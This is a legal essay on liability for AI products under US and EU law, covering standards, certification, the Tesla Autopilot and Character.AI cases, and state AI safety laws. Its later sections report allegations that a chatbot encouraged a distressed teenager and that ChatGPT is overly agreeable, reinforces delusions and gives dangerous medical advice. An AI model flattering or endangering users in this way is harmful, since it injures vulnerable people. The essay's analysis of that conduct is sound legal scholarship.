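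Whether a party can use a later standard as evidence depends on what it wants to prove. In *Fillingane v Siemens* (2002), the Mississippi Supreme Court held that a standard published in 1975 could not by itself show what the industry knew in 1974. But in *Sappington v Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let an expert use a later standard to show that a safer lift had been technically feasible. If no standards body requires tests on bad lines until 2031, the family could use the new requirement to show that such tests were possible in 2029, but not that the supplier knew it needed them.

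Courts also check whom a standard addresses. In *Noskowiak v Bobst* (2005), a federal court rejected an expert's reliance on workplace safety rules in a case against a manufacturer, because the rules applied to employers. In *Whyte v Stanley Works* (2003), a manufacturer offered a hammer standard to show that the user had misused the hammer. The Ohio court excluded the standard because jurors might have thought it legally bound the user. The triage supplier would face the same objection if it cited a voluntary guideline under which nurses should read every transcript in full.

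In *Fayerweather v Menard* (2003), a Wisconsin court noted evidence that the committee behind a standard might not represent a broad cross-section of interests. A lawyer could ask similar questions about the companies whose employees draft Europe's AI standards.

A standard can also show that a company misled its customers. In *Herrera v Sherrill* (2023), a federal court in Maryland allowed an expert to testify that the defendant had advertised compliance with certain standards without testing for it. An AI supplier that advertises its tool as "robust to ISO standards" could face a legal claim that would not exist without the advertisement.

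### From inadmissible evidence to a full defence

Pennsylvania goes further than most states in limiting the value of compliance. In *Sullivan v Werner* (2023), a carpenter had fallen through the platform of a mobile scaffold. The manufacturer wanted to tell the jury that the scaffold met government and industry standards, but the state's Supreme Court upheld the decision to exclude this evidence. The court reasoned that in a design-defect claim, evidence of compliance "diverts attention from the product's attributes" to the maker's conduct and a standards body's opinion.

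The rule applies to design-defect claims but not to negligence claims, so the triage supplier could show its compliance records only in the negligence claim. In the design-defect claim, it could presumably still present the underlying test results, which describe the tool itself. Distinguishing compliance records from test results is sensible for a quality management standard like EN 18286. It makes less sense for a standard that sets an error limit, because the committee's choice of limit may be some of the best evidence of what experts consider acceptable.

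Michigan and Texas give compliance much more weight. Their laws presume that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met certain government safety standards that address the danger, but an injured person can rebut that presumption. In *Mutual Insurance v Royal Appliance* (2004), a federal appeals court applied Michigan's presumption to a product that met a private safety standard because a federal agency had adopted it. In *Toyota v Reavis* (2021), a Texas court let the plaintiffs overcome the presumption with evidence that a federal car safety standard was inadequate to protect the public. A voluntary AI standard would not trigger either presumption unless an agency made it part of its rules.

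Michigan once made compliance a nearly complete defence for drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The state repealed that protection in 2023.

Federal law can also override state injury law. In *Geier v Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because the federal safety standard had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of protection. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), it held that the FDA's full premarket approval of a medical device blocks most state claims about the device's safety. In *Medtronic v Lohr* (1996), the court had refused similar protection to the maker of a device that went through a lighter review. If the triage tool were sold in the United States as a medical device, the type of FDA review it went through could therefore affect the developer's liability more than any technical standard.

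### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new product liability law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, but it does not cover free and open-source software developed and supplied non-commercially. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the hospital would have to rely on its contract. Individuals can claim mainly for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to their property.

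A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Compliance with a standard is relevant but does not settle whether a product is defective, because a judge must consider all the circumstances, including the relevant safety requirements, foreseeable use, and how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product.

The family still has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link, but the directive helps with the evidence. If the family presents enough to make its claim plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. The court can also require the supplier to present the evidence in an understandable form, rather than as thousands of pages of raw logs. If the supplier fails to disclose what the court ordered, the court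 presumes that the tool was defective. A rule like this would have helped the sub-postmasters who could not get Fujitsu's error log.

The court also presumes a defect if the family shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The AI Act's robustness requirement would probably qualify once it applies. The duty to test is less certain to qualify, because the supplier could argue that poor testing is a fault in its conduct rather than in the product. The family could answer that the Act lists risk management, which includes testing, among the requirements for the system itself.

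Failing to follow a voluntary standard does not trigger the presumption of defect. Following a harmonised standard makes that presumption harder to use, because the family would first have to rebut the presumption of conformity. If the family couldn't do so, it could still try to prove that the tool was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

Another rule applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the family to prove a defect or causal link, even with the supplier's disclosure. The family then need only show that the defect or link is "likely", and the court must presume it. This could help considerably in Germany, where judges must normally be fully convinced. In Ireland, which uses the balance of probabilities, someone who has shown that a defect is likely seems to have proved it already. The rule would add little there unless judges interpret "likely" as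 a lower standard than "more likely than not".

The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. In 1997, under the previous directive, the Court of Justice held that this means the most advanced accessible knowledge, not the industry's usual practice. A supplier therefore could not rely on a standard that lagged behind published research. If the supplier keeps control of the product through updates, the relevant period includes the time after the sale. Member states may exclude this defence under certain conditions.

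The defence looks weak for the triage tool because anyone could have tested it on calls with poor sound. A rare failure in a neural network is harder to classify. If one odd combination of words makes the tool rank a heart attack as a 5, an engineer could have found the failure by trying that combination, but nobody may have had a practical way to know which of countless combinations to try. A court would have to decide whether a defect counts as discoverable when engineers could have found it only by luck.

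EU states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive does not itself impose duties on private companies, so a family in a state that missed the deadline could not rely on the text alone against the supplier. National judges would still have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the family might be able to claim compensation from the state. National law still mostly governs claims for carelessness. The EU planned a separate AI Liability Directive to help with these claims but abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

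### The emergency call under both systems

Suppose the triage supplier followed all the relevant standards, but none required tests on bad phone lines. The man's family sues the supplier after his death.

| | United States | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool a product? | Courts may disagree about software | Yes |
| What does meeting a voluntary standard do? | Usually counts as evidence, but Pennsylvania excludes it in design-defect claims | Counts as evidence, and a harmonised standard also makes a breach of the AI Act harder to show |
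| What does breaking a mandatory safety rule do? | Often strong evidence or proof of a defect or carelessness, but there is no federal equivalent of the AI Act | The court presumes a defect if the rule was meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| Who has to prove that the tool's error caused the death? | The family | The family, unless a presumption applies |
| What if the hospital was also at fault? | In some states, the supplier pays only its share | The supplier owes the family the full amount and may seek a contribution from the hospital |

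The clearest difference could be in causation. Suppose a cardiologist testifies that the man would have had a 40% chance of surviving if an ambulance had come at once. In most American states the family would lose because he would probably have died anyway, though some states compensate patients for a lost chance of survival in medical cases.

Under the directive, if the tool was defective and such a defect typically causes this kind of death, the court presumes that the defect caused the death. The supplier then has to show that the man would have died anyway. The cardiologist estimates a 60% chance of this, which could be enough for the supplier to win in Ireland. A German judge would have to be convinced of it, and 60% would not normally be enough, so the family would probably win there.

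### Benavides v Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom explained that a product can be defective even if it complies with industry standards (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). She let the plaintiffs' safety expert, Mary Cummings, tell the jury that Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the roads it was designed for was a design defect. Tesla had argued that no standard from ISO or SAE, an engineering association, supported the claim that it should have set such a limit. Cummings also had evidence that a limit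 was feasible: General Motors already restricted its own system, federal accident investigators had recommended that Tesla restrict Autopilot, and Tesla's expert admitted that Tesla could have done so.

According to Hurwitz and Lu, the judge let Tesla support its case with SAE's classification of driving automation, under which a system like Autopilot needs a driver's constant supervision. The law firm WSHB explains in *Benavides v. Tesla* that she thought a reasonable jury could find a defect under either the consumer-expectations or the risk-utility test.

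The case also involved a dispute about human oversight. Tesla measured the force of drivers' hands on the steering wheel to check whether they were paying attention. The car had detected McGee's hands during the 20 seconds before the crash, so Tesla argued that any delay in its hands-off warnings was irrelevant. The judge answered that this was "precisely the problem", because McGee's hands were on the wheel while his attention was elsewhere. The same reasoning would apply if the triage supplier relied on a record that the nurse had clicked "accept".

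In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. This was the first federal jury verdict about a fatal accident involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

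In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting the appeal argue that three features the plaintiffs wanted were not industry custom in 2019: limits on where Autopilot could operate, cameras to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Such braking could also have made cars stop for no reason and caused other crashes. The groups add that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's driver-assistance features, and that large verdicts will discourage companies from offering safety technology.

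The argument from custom is weak for the limits on where Autopilot could operate, because Tesla could have imposed such limits and at least one competitor had done so on its own system. The argument is stronger for the braking system because, according to the brief, no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a product by the technical knowledge available when the company made it.

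Compliance may matter more to the punitive damages. In *Tesla v Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in a similar case, partly because Autopilot complied with all industry and regulatory standards. Hurwitz and Lu also found that courts generally refuse punitive damages against companies that followed the relevant standards. If the federal appeals court rejects the punitive damages but upholds the rest of the verdict, Tesla will owe about $43 million instead of $243 million.

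The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. The appeal was pending in August 2026, according to the Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

### Is a chatbot a product?

Nobody doubted that a Tesla is a product, but an American company that offers AI over the internet may try to avoid product liability law by arguing that it provides a service or that its system's output is speech.

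Character.AI's developer made the speech argument in *Garcia v Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of the company's chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage. She also allowed product liability claims about defects in the app itself, rather than the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

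That distinction could be hard to apply. The lack of an age check or a way to report dangerous conversations is clearly a feature of the app. But a model's tendency to encourage a distressed user appears only in its words, even though training produced it. A court could treat this as a design defect if experts showed that the tendency recurred across many conversations and that a different design would have reduced it.

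The parties settled before trial. Hurwitz and Lu cite January 2026 reports that this and related cases settled on undisclosed terms that still needed court approval. They warn that early settlements may slow the development of the law, although companies may still change their products to avoid further suits. No appeals court reviewed the Florida judge's ruling, so other judges do not have to follow it.

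The EU directive covers chatbots as software, but its recitals distinguish products from information. In 2021 the Court of Justice held, under the previous directive, that an incorrect health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the company might cite this ruling, and the injured user would answer that the software had malfunctioned when it gave the advice.

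### Should compliance give developers a safe harbour?

A safe harbour is a law that protects companies from some claims if they meet stated conditions. Since 2018, for example, Ohio has given businesses a defence against certain data breach claims if their cybersecurity programme follows a recognised framework. California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed similar protection for AI developers against injury claims if an approved private body had certified their models. It did not become law that year.

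Supporters of this protection want developers to know what the law requires before they release a product. A supplier that can't predict what a jury will call adequate may spend too much on tests that look good in court, or keep a useful tool off the market. If the triage tool would save more callers than it harmed, delaying it would also cause deaths. Protection can also encourage developers to adopt a demanding standard. Kierans and colleagues propose that a US federal body certify AI developers' safety practices and that certified developers have their liability capped. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits liability for nuclear accidents. They acknowledge that such a cap does not limit the harm an accident can cause.

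Opponents worry that suppliers will neglect risks that the standard leaves out. In the earlier example, a test costing €60,000 would have avoided an expected loss of €150,000. A supplier that expects to pay for the loss will run the test. If the standard doesn't require the test and compliance gives full immunity, the supplier saves €60,000 by skipping it, and callers bear the larger expected loss.

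Large companies may also influence the standard that protects them. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that established companies tend to capture rules written for a specific technology, that such rules go out of date, and that general injury law adapts better. He mainly criticises new restrictions on technology, but his argument applies at least as well to a rule that protects developers who follow a particular standard.

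In *The T.J. Hooper* and later cases, custom had some value as evidence because it reflected accumulated experience. Hurwitz and Lu point out that AI standards are arriving before much of that experience exists. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) reports that few respondents to the US agency's consultation on AI accountability discussed safe harbours, and that some of them doubted whether AI developers should have one. More supported protecting researchers who test AI systems in good faith. That protection seems easier to justify because their testing can uncover failures the developer missed.

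A rebuttable presumption like the one in Texas would be a better compromise than immunity. It could protect a developer only against claims about risks the standard addresses, and it could end if the developer knew of a danger and did nothing. The triage supplier would then benefit from meeting a detailed robustness standard that covered bad phone lines, but not from following EN 18286.

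## What does a certificate of conformity settle?

The supplier of the emergency call tool holds a notified body's certificate and will show it to the judge. The certificate is evidence that an outside organisation examined the tool or the supplier's procedures and was satisfied. It allows the supplier to sell the tool, but it probably won't stop a court from finding the tool unsafe in a claim for damages.

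### From technical file to CE marking

Under the AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must write technical documentation, often called the technical file. The file describes what the system is for, how the supplier built and tested it, and how people can oversee it. The supplier also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

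The type of system determines who checks all this. According to the European Commission's official online text, *Article 43*, suppliers assess their own systems for most uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education and emergency calls. SpringLex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) reproduces the steps. The supplier checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, that the technical file shows a compliant product, and that its development process and monitoring after sale match the file.

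Suppliers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise, a notified body must do the assessment. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The emergency call tool has an outside assessor only because it is also a medical device.

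Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body assessing a biometric system examines the supplier's quality management system and technical file, and continues to monitor the supplier after approval. It can demand more tests or run its own, and as a last resort it can access the trained model. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate for up to four years, or five for AI in products with their own safety laws. The supplier can renew the certificate after another assessment.

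The supplier then signs a declaration that the system complies with EU law and adds the CE marking as a sign of this to buyers and regulators. Systems that suppliers assessed themselves also carry the marking, so the marking alone doesn't show that an outsider checked anything. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears next to the marking.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the supplier planned and documented at the first assessment do not. A judge should therefore check whether the certificate covers the version that ranked the fatal call. If the supplier replaced the speech recognition software after the assessment and had not planned to, the certificate probably does not cover the new version.

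### Challenging the presumption, or a refusal

A certificate is separate from the presumption of conformity, though suppliers sometimes treat them as the same thing. Under Article 40, the presumption comes from following a harmonised standard, so a supplier that assessed itself can benefit from it without a certificate. A notified body can certify a system that follows no harmonised standard, but the presumption then does not apply.

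A regulator can argue that the presumption does not apply, either because the supplier skipped a test that the standard requires or because the standard does not cover the requirement in dispute. If the supplier followed a standard on robustness, the regulator has to show that the tool still falls short of the Act, probably by running its own tests. An EU country can also object to the standard, and the Commission can then withdraw the standard's citation from the Official Journal.

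A notified body that refuses a certificate must give detailed reasons, and Article 44 requires an appeal procedure to be available. The article does not specify who hears the appeal or how closely they must review the decision. The supplier would probably complain to the notified body first and then sue it. A judge who found that the body had misread the Act would be more likely to order the body to reconsider than to declare the tool compliant. The supplier could also try another notified body, but these bodies must tell one another about refusals.

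### Do official approvals bind a court?

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, a national authority must approve that type of vehicle. In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG & Ors* (2024), an early High Court ruling in the English diesel litigation, Mr Justice Constable decided whether the German authority's decisions bind an English court on the presence of a defeat device.

| Decision by the German authority | What it does | Does it bind the court in a damages claim? |
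|---|---|---|
| Type approval | Allows the maker to sell a type of vehicle | No |
| Recall decision | Finds an unlawful device and orders the maker to remove it | Yes, as the parties agreed, unless an appeal in Germany succeeds |
| Mandatory update decision | Approves the new software that a recall required | No |
| Voluntary update decision | Approves new software that no recall required | No |

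The judge relied first on German law. Germany's civil courts hold that a type approval covers a type of vehicle, not individual cars. They also treat a statement in an update decision that the remaining devices are lawful as part of the authority's reasoning, not its binding decision. Constable thought it would be absurd for such a decision to block an English claim but not the same claim in Germany. Volkswagen supported Mercedes in London while arguing in a German case that update decisions contain no finding about unlawful devices.

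Constable added that even if these approvals were binding in Germany, they would not defeat a buyer's claim for damages in England. They would prevent anyone from asking an English court to declare the sale or registration of the cars unlawful, but a buyer can seek compensation for a defeat device without challenging the approval. The manufacturer takes part in the approval procedure and has a month to appeal, while a buyer may not hear of the decision for years. This difference also explains why a recall decision can fairly bind the manufacturer.

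The ruling also limits what an approval can prove. Constable concluded that the German authority does not decide whether a device is lawful unless the manufacturer has told the authority about it. Similarly, if the technical file for the emergency call tool never mentioned bad phone lines, the certificate is poor evidence that the notified body considered them.

The EU's Court of Justice had not directly settled the question by August 2025, when its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-666/23* (2025) held that a carmaker cannot escape liability because an authority approved the vehicle type, or even the device at issue. Approval does not necessarily mean that the authority agreed with the carmaker's view of the law. National courts may limit compensation to 15% of the car's price, as long as this adequately covers the buyer's loss.

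These cases concern approvals by a public authority. A certificate from a notified body, which is usually a private company, is even less likely to bind a civil court. A legislature can give an approval more force, as Congress did for medical devices that the FDA has fully reviewed, but the AI Act contains no such rule for damages claims.

### The implants with the wrong gel

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, approved its quality management system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004 TÜV also certified the design of the implants, which specified a gel from the supplier NuSil. But PIP had been filling many implants with an unapproved industrial gel since October 2002. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010. By then PIP had sold almost a million implants, according to *Prothèses PIP*,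 a report in the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin.

PIP became insolvent, so many women sued TÜV. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000 in Germany. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. According to the German court that referred the case, TÜV never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. TÜV said its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

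The Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But it must stay alert, and if there is evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate can remain in force. The Court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but that national law determines when they can claim compensation from a careless notified body.

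Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's appeal in June 2017, according to the case history published with an earlier order (Bundesgerichtshof (2016)). The lower court had found that regular announced visits were enough because TÜV had no reason to suspect PIP. In a different implant case, the same court held in *Urteil vom 27. Februar 2020* (2020) that the rules for notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, so German law does not rule out a claim against a notified body that breaks them.

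French courts found TÜV liable in 2013, then cleared it on appeal in 2015. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, ordered a new trial in 2018. In a separate case with thousands of claimants, the court upheld the finding that TÜV was at fault (Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023)).

The evidence in that case was much stronger than in Schmitt's. TÜV's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department, and some of them told criminal investigators that the supply of raw materials was one of the first things they looked at. PIP's records showed that it bought no NuSil gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 implants that year. PIP had deleted its purchases of the industrial gel from its database but had not added false purchases of the approved gel.

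TÜV argued that spotting the mismatch would have required a complex comparison of orders, stocks and production for many products. That might excuse missing a small shortfall, but it is a weak excuse for missing a year without any purchases. The French courts held that the mismatch called for an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the industrial gel only when they knew auditors were coming.

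The Cour de cassation rejected part of the lower court's decision, which had held TÜV responsible for implants sold since April 2001. That date was before the fraud began and more than three years before the audit that should have exposed it. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory and sent the question of compensation to the appeal court in Lyon. In another case, the Paris appeal court limited TÜV's liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010 (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*). Individual awards have varied too. In February 2023, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each (Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023)).

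### What an AI assessor should notice

If courts applied the same approach to AI, a notified body would not have to look for fraud everywhere, but it could not ignore records that contradict each other. Suppose a supplier states in its technical file that doctors checked the correct ranking for all 40,000 test calls, but its invoices show that it paid them for only 200 hours. At two minutes per call, they could have checked about 6,000. An assessor who has seen both documents should ask who checked the other 34,000.

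The dead man's family would still have to show that the notified body should have noticed the problem before his call, and that a proper investigation would have led the supplier to fix the tool or stop selling it in time. A notified body that missed a contradiction in a file it received a week before the man's death would have a good defence.

After the PIP scandal, the European Commission recommended unannounced audits of medical device makers, in a text that Lexaris reproduces. The EU gave notified bodies stronger powers in 2017, though the French medical journal Prescrire expected these to take several years to have an effect. The AI Act requires periodic audits but does not mention unannounced ones. A surprise visit to a software company's office might reveal little about its model. The assessor would learn more by sending test calls to the live tool without warning, so that the supplier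 could not prepare a special version.

PIP's approved quality management system described the right gel, but the company used another one. Even when a company follows its approved procedures, its product may not work well enough. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the AI quality management standard from CEN-CENELEC, defines effectiveness as the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved". A supplier that planned to test its tool only on clear calls, and did so, would be effective by this definition. A certificate based on the standard would therefore not show that a given model works on calls over bad lines.

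Such a certificate still has some value in court. If the supplier's procedures required it to investigate every complaint within 30 days and it ignored six complaints about missing words, its own documents would help prove that it was careless.

### The maker chooses and pays

Under Article 43, a supplier that needs a notified body to assess a biometric system can usually choose any notified body, and the supplier pays the fee. A strict notified body therefore risks losing customers to a lenient one.

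There is good evidence from pollution auditing that it matters how auditors are chosen and paid. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the companies that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

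Defenders of the current system reply that certifiers have strong reasons to be careful. A national authority can suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation, without which the body cannot issue certificates. Certifiers also risk being sued. The reinsurer Gen Re (2019) counted more than 400,000 potential claimants worldwide over PIP's implants, and thought that many sued the notified body partly because PIP had too little insurance. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, and insurers may charge careless ones more. A certifier that wants to stay in business for decades also has a reputation to protect.

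These pressures probably deter obvious negligence, but they work slowly. French courts were still deciding what TÜV owed 13 years after inspectors discovered the fraud. Reputation is a weaker safeguard, because few patients know which company certified a device, and the certifier's repeat business comes from manufacturers. Assigning assessors at random, as in Gujarat, would be a more direct solution if enough of them understand the technology.

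Europe may have too few outside assessors for biometric systems. If the harmonised standards on robustness and human oversight are still missing when the duties begin in December 2027, and the Commission has not adopted common specifications, suppliers of these systems will not be able to assess themselves and will all need an outside assessor at about the same time. A shortage would make it harder for suppliers to switch to a lenient assessor, but it would also make authorities reluctant to suspend a bad one.

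Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. These audits will need some of the same scarce experts, and a developer may release and replace several models between audits. An audit of the developer's procedures would also share the weakness of a quality management certificate, unless the auditors test the models themselves.

An audit report could still help or hurt the developer in a later lawsuit. If the auditors found no problems, the developer would present the report as evidence of care, and the other side would ask which models and risks the auditors had examined. If the auditors warned of a danger and the developer did nothing, the report would help prove that the developer knew about it.

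## What can courts decide when a regulator enforces the rules?

An American attorney general usually sues the developer, and the court decides for itself whether the developer broke the law. The European Commission makes that decision itself, and judges review it only if the developer challenges it. European judges may therefore examine the same test results much less closely than an American trial court would.

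### Holding a company to its own framework

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train the largest AI models. Its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (official summary of the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*). The framework must describe how the company decides, using thresholds it sets itself, whether a model could cause a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and what safeguards it would then apply.

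Under the statute, a large developer commits a breach if it does any of the following:

- It fails to publish or send a required document.
- It fails to report a critical safety incident.
- It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework.
- It fails to follow its framework.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation (Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*). None of the four breaches depends on whether the model was safe. The law's opening findings say that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" (California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025)), but the law sets no penalty for carelessness itself.

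New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that a March 2026 amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general can sue over reporting failures and false statements, but the Act gives private individuals no right to sue (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). A company that falsely claims to follow its framework would risk a suit. A new state office can also make rules under the Act (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Those rules could give judges more detail to apply than the frameworks alone.

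A court can judge whether a company kept a promise more easily than whether its model is safe. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for at least four weeks before release. A judge can check this against contracts, emails and the release date. If the law instead required the model to be "safe", the judge would have to decide which dangers count, how to measure them and how much risk is acceptable. By making a specific promise, the company has already answered some of these questions, and it can hardly object that its own standard is technically naive.

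The drawback is that companies can promise less. A company that promises four weeks of testing is in breach if it stops after three, but a promise of "appropriate" testing leaves the court with another open clause to interpret. SB 53 lists the subjects that a framework must cover, but not how strict it must be. A company can also loosen its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the law sets no standard for those reasons.

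Several late amendments narrowed the law, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. One exempts false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so the attorney general may need internal records to show what the company knew. Another keeps risk assessments of models used only inside the company out of public view. The state receives confidential summaries of these assessments, but outsiders will have little chance of noticing if a company breaks its framework's promises about its internal models.

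### One threshold in practice

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework shows how much a published threshold can leave open to interpretation. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novice could have done with tools available in 2021. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

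The best evidence that a model had crossed this threshold would be a controlled trial. Researchers would give some novices the model and others only 2021 tools, and set both groups harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. Suppose 10 of 200 novices succeed without the model and 20 of 200 succeed with it. Even if everyone accepts that the difference is real, the model has doubled the success rate but raised it by only five percentage points. It is unclear under the framework whether that increase is "meaningful". The experts would also disagree about how well success at harmless tasks predicts success with a real weapon.

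A judge could rule more confidently on the comparison group. If the company let that group use a 2025 chatbot, the new model would appear to add less help than in the comparison the framework calls for.

It is also unclear whose judgement decides whether a model has reached the threshold. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership takes the final decision. That procedure would support the company if it argued in court that it followed the framework as long as its leaders honestly concluded that the model was below "High". The attorney general would answer that the threshold describes what the model can do, whatever the leaders believed, and the wording of the threshold supports that reading.

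A court would probably accept the company's documented judgement about ambiguous results. It could still find a breach if the company skipped the evaluation, or if it released the model without the required safeguards even though it had classified the model as "High" in its own records. The judge would not have to define "meaningful" in either case.

The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would be hard to judge whether the competitor's safeguards were comparable. But OpenAI has to acknowledge the change publicly, and a court can easily check whether it did.

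### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general can also use older consumer protection laws, which prohibit companies from misleading their customers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable, that the chatbot can reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice, and that the company misled consumers about its safety. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states are following an approach that won $942 million from Meta.

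OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect". It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

As with the safety frameworks, the court can compare the company's words with the facts, but "safe" is a much vaguer promise than four weeks of testing. American courts usually treat general praise of a product as sales talk that no sensible customer would rely on. OpenAI could argue that nobody understands "safe" to mean that a chatbot never gives bad advice. The states would have a stronger case if they could point to a specific claim. If OpenAI had told parents, for example, that ChatGPT always refers users who mention suicide to a crisis line, an expert could search the conversation logs for failures. Internal reports of such failures from before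 the company made the claim would be even stronger evidence.

The protections only partly answer this kind of claim. They are evidence that the company took some care, but a company can add parental controls to a product and still exaggerate how well they work.

The remedies could be harder for a court to rule on than the accusations. A judge can find that a statement was misleading without knowing how to make a chatbot safe. But Xinhua reports that some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be demonstrated. To enforce that restriction, a judge would have to decide what counts as a demonstration.

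### How closely judges review a regulator's finding

EU judges don't usually redo a technical assessment that an authority has already made. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the maker of virginiamycin, an antibiotic used in animal feed, challenged an EU ban. The Council feared that the drug would help create resistant bacteria that could infect people, although the EU's scientific committee had advised that the evidence did not justify a ban. The court upheld the ban. It held that in complex scientific matters it should look only for a manifest error, a misuse of power or a clear excess of discretion. The institutions could reject their scientists' advice, but they had to give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

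The Court of Justice showed in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) that this review can still be demanding. The Commission had blocked a merger because it predicted that Tetra Laval would use its dominance in drinks cartons to take over the market for machines that make plastic bottles. The Court agreed that the Commission had some discretion in economic matters, but ruled against it. The Court held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion.

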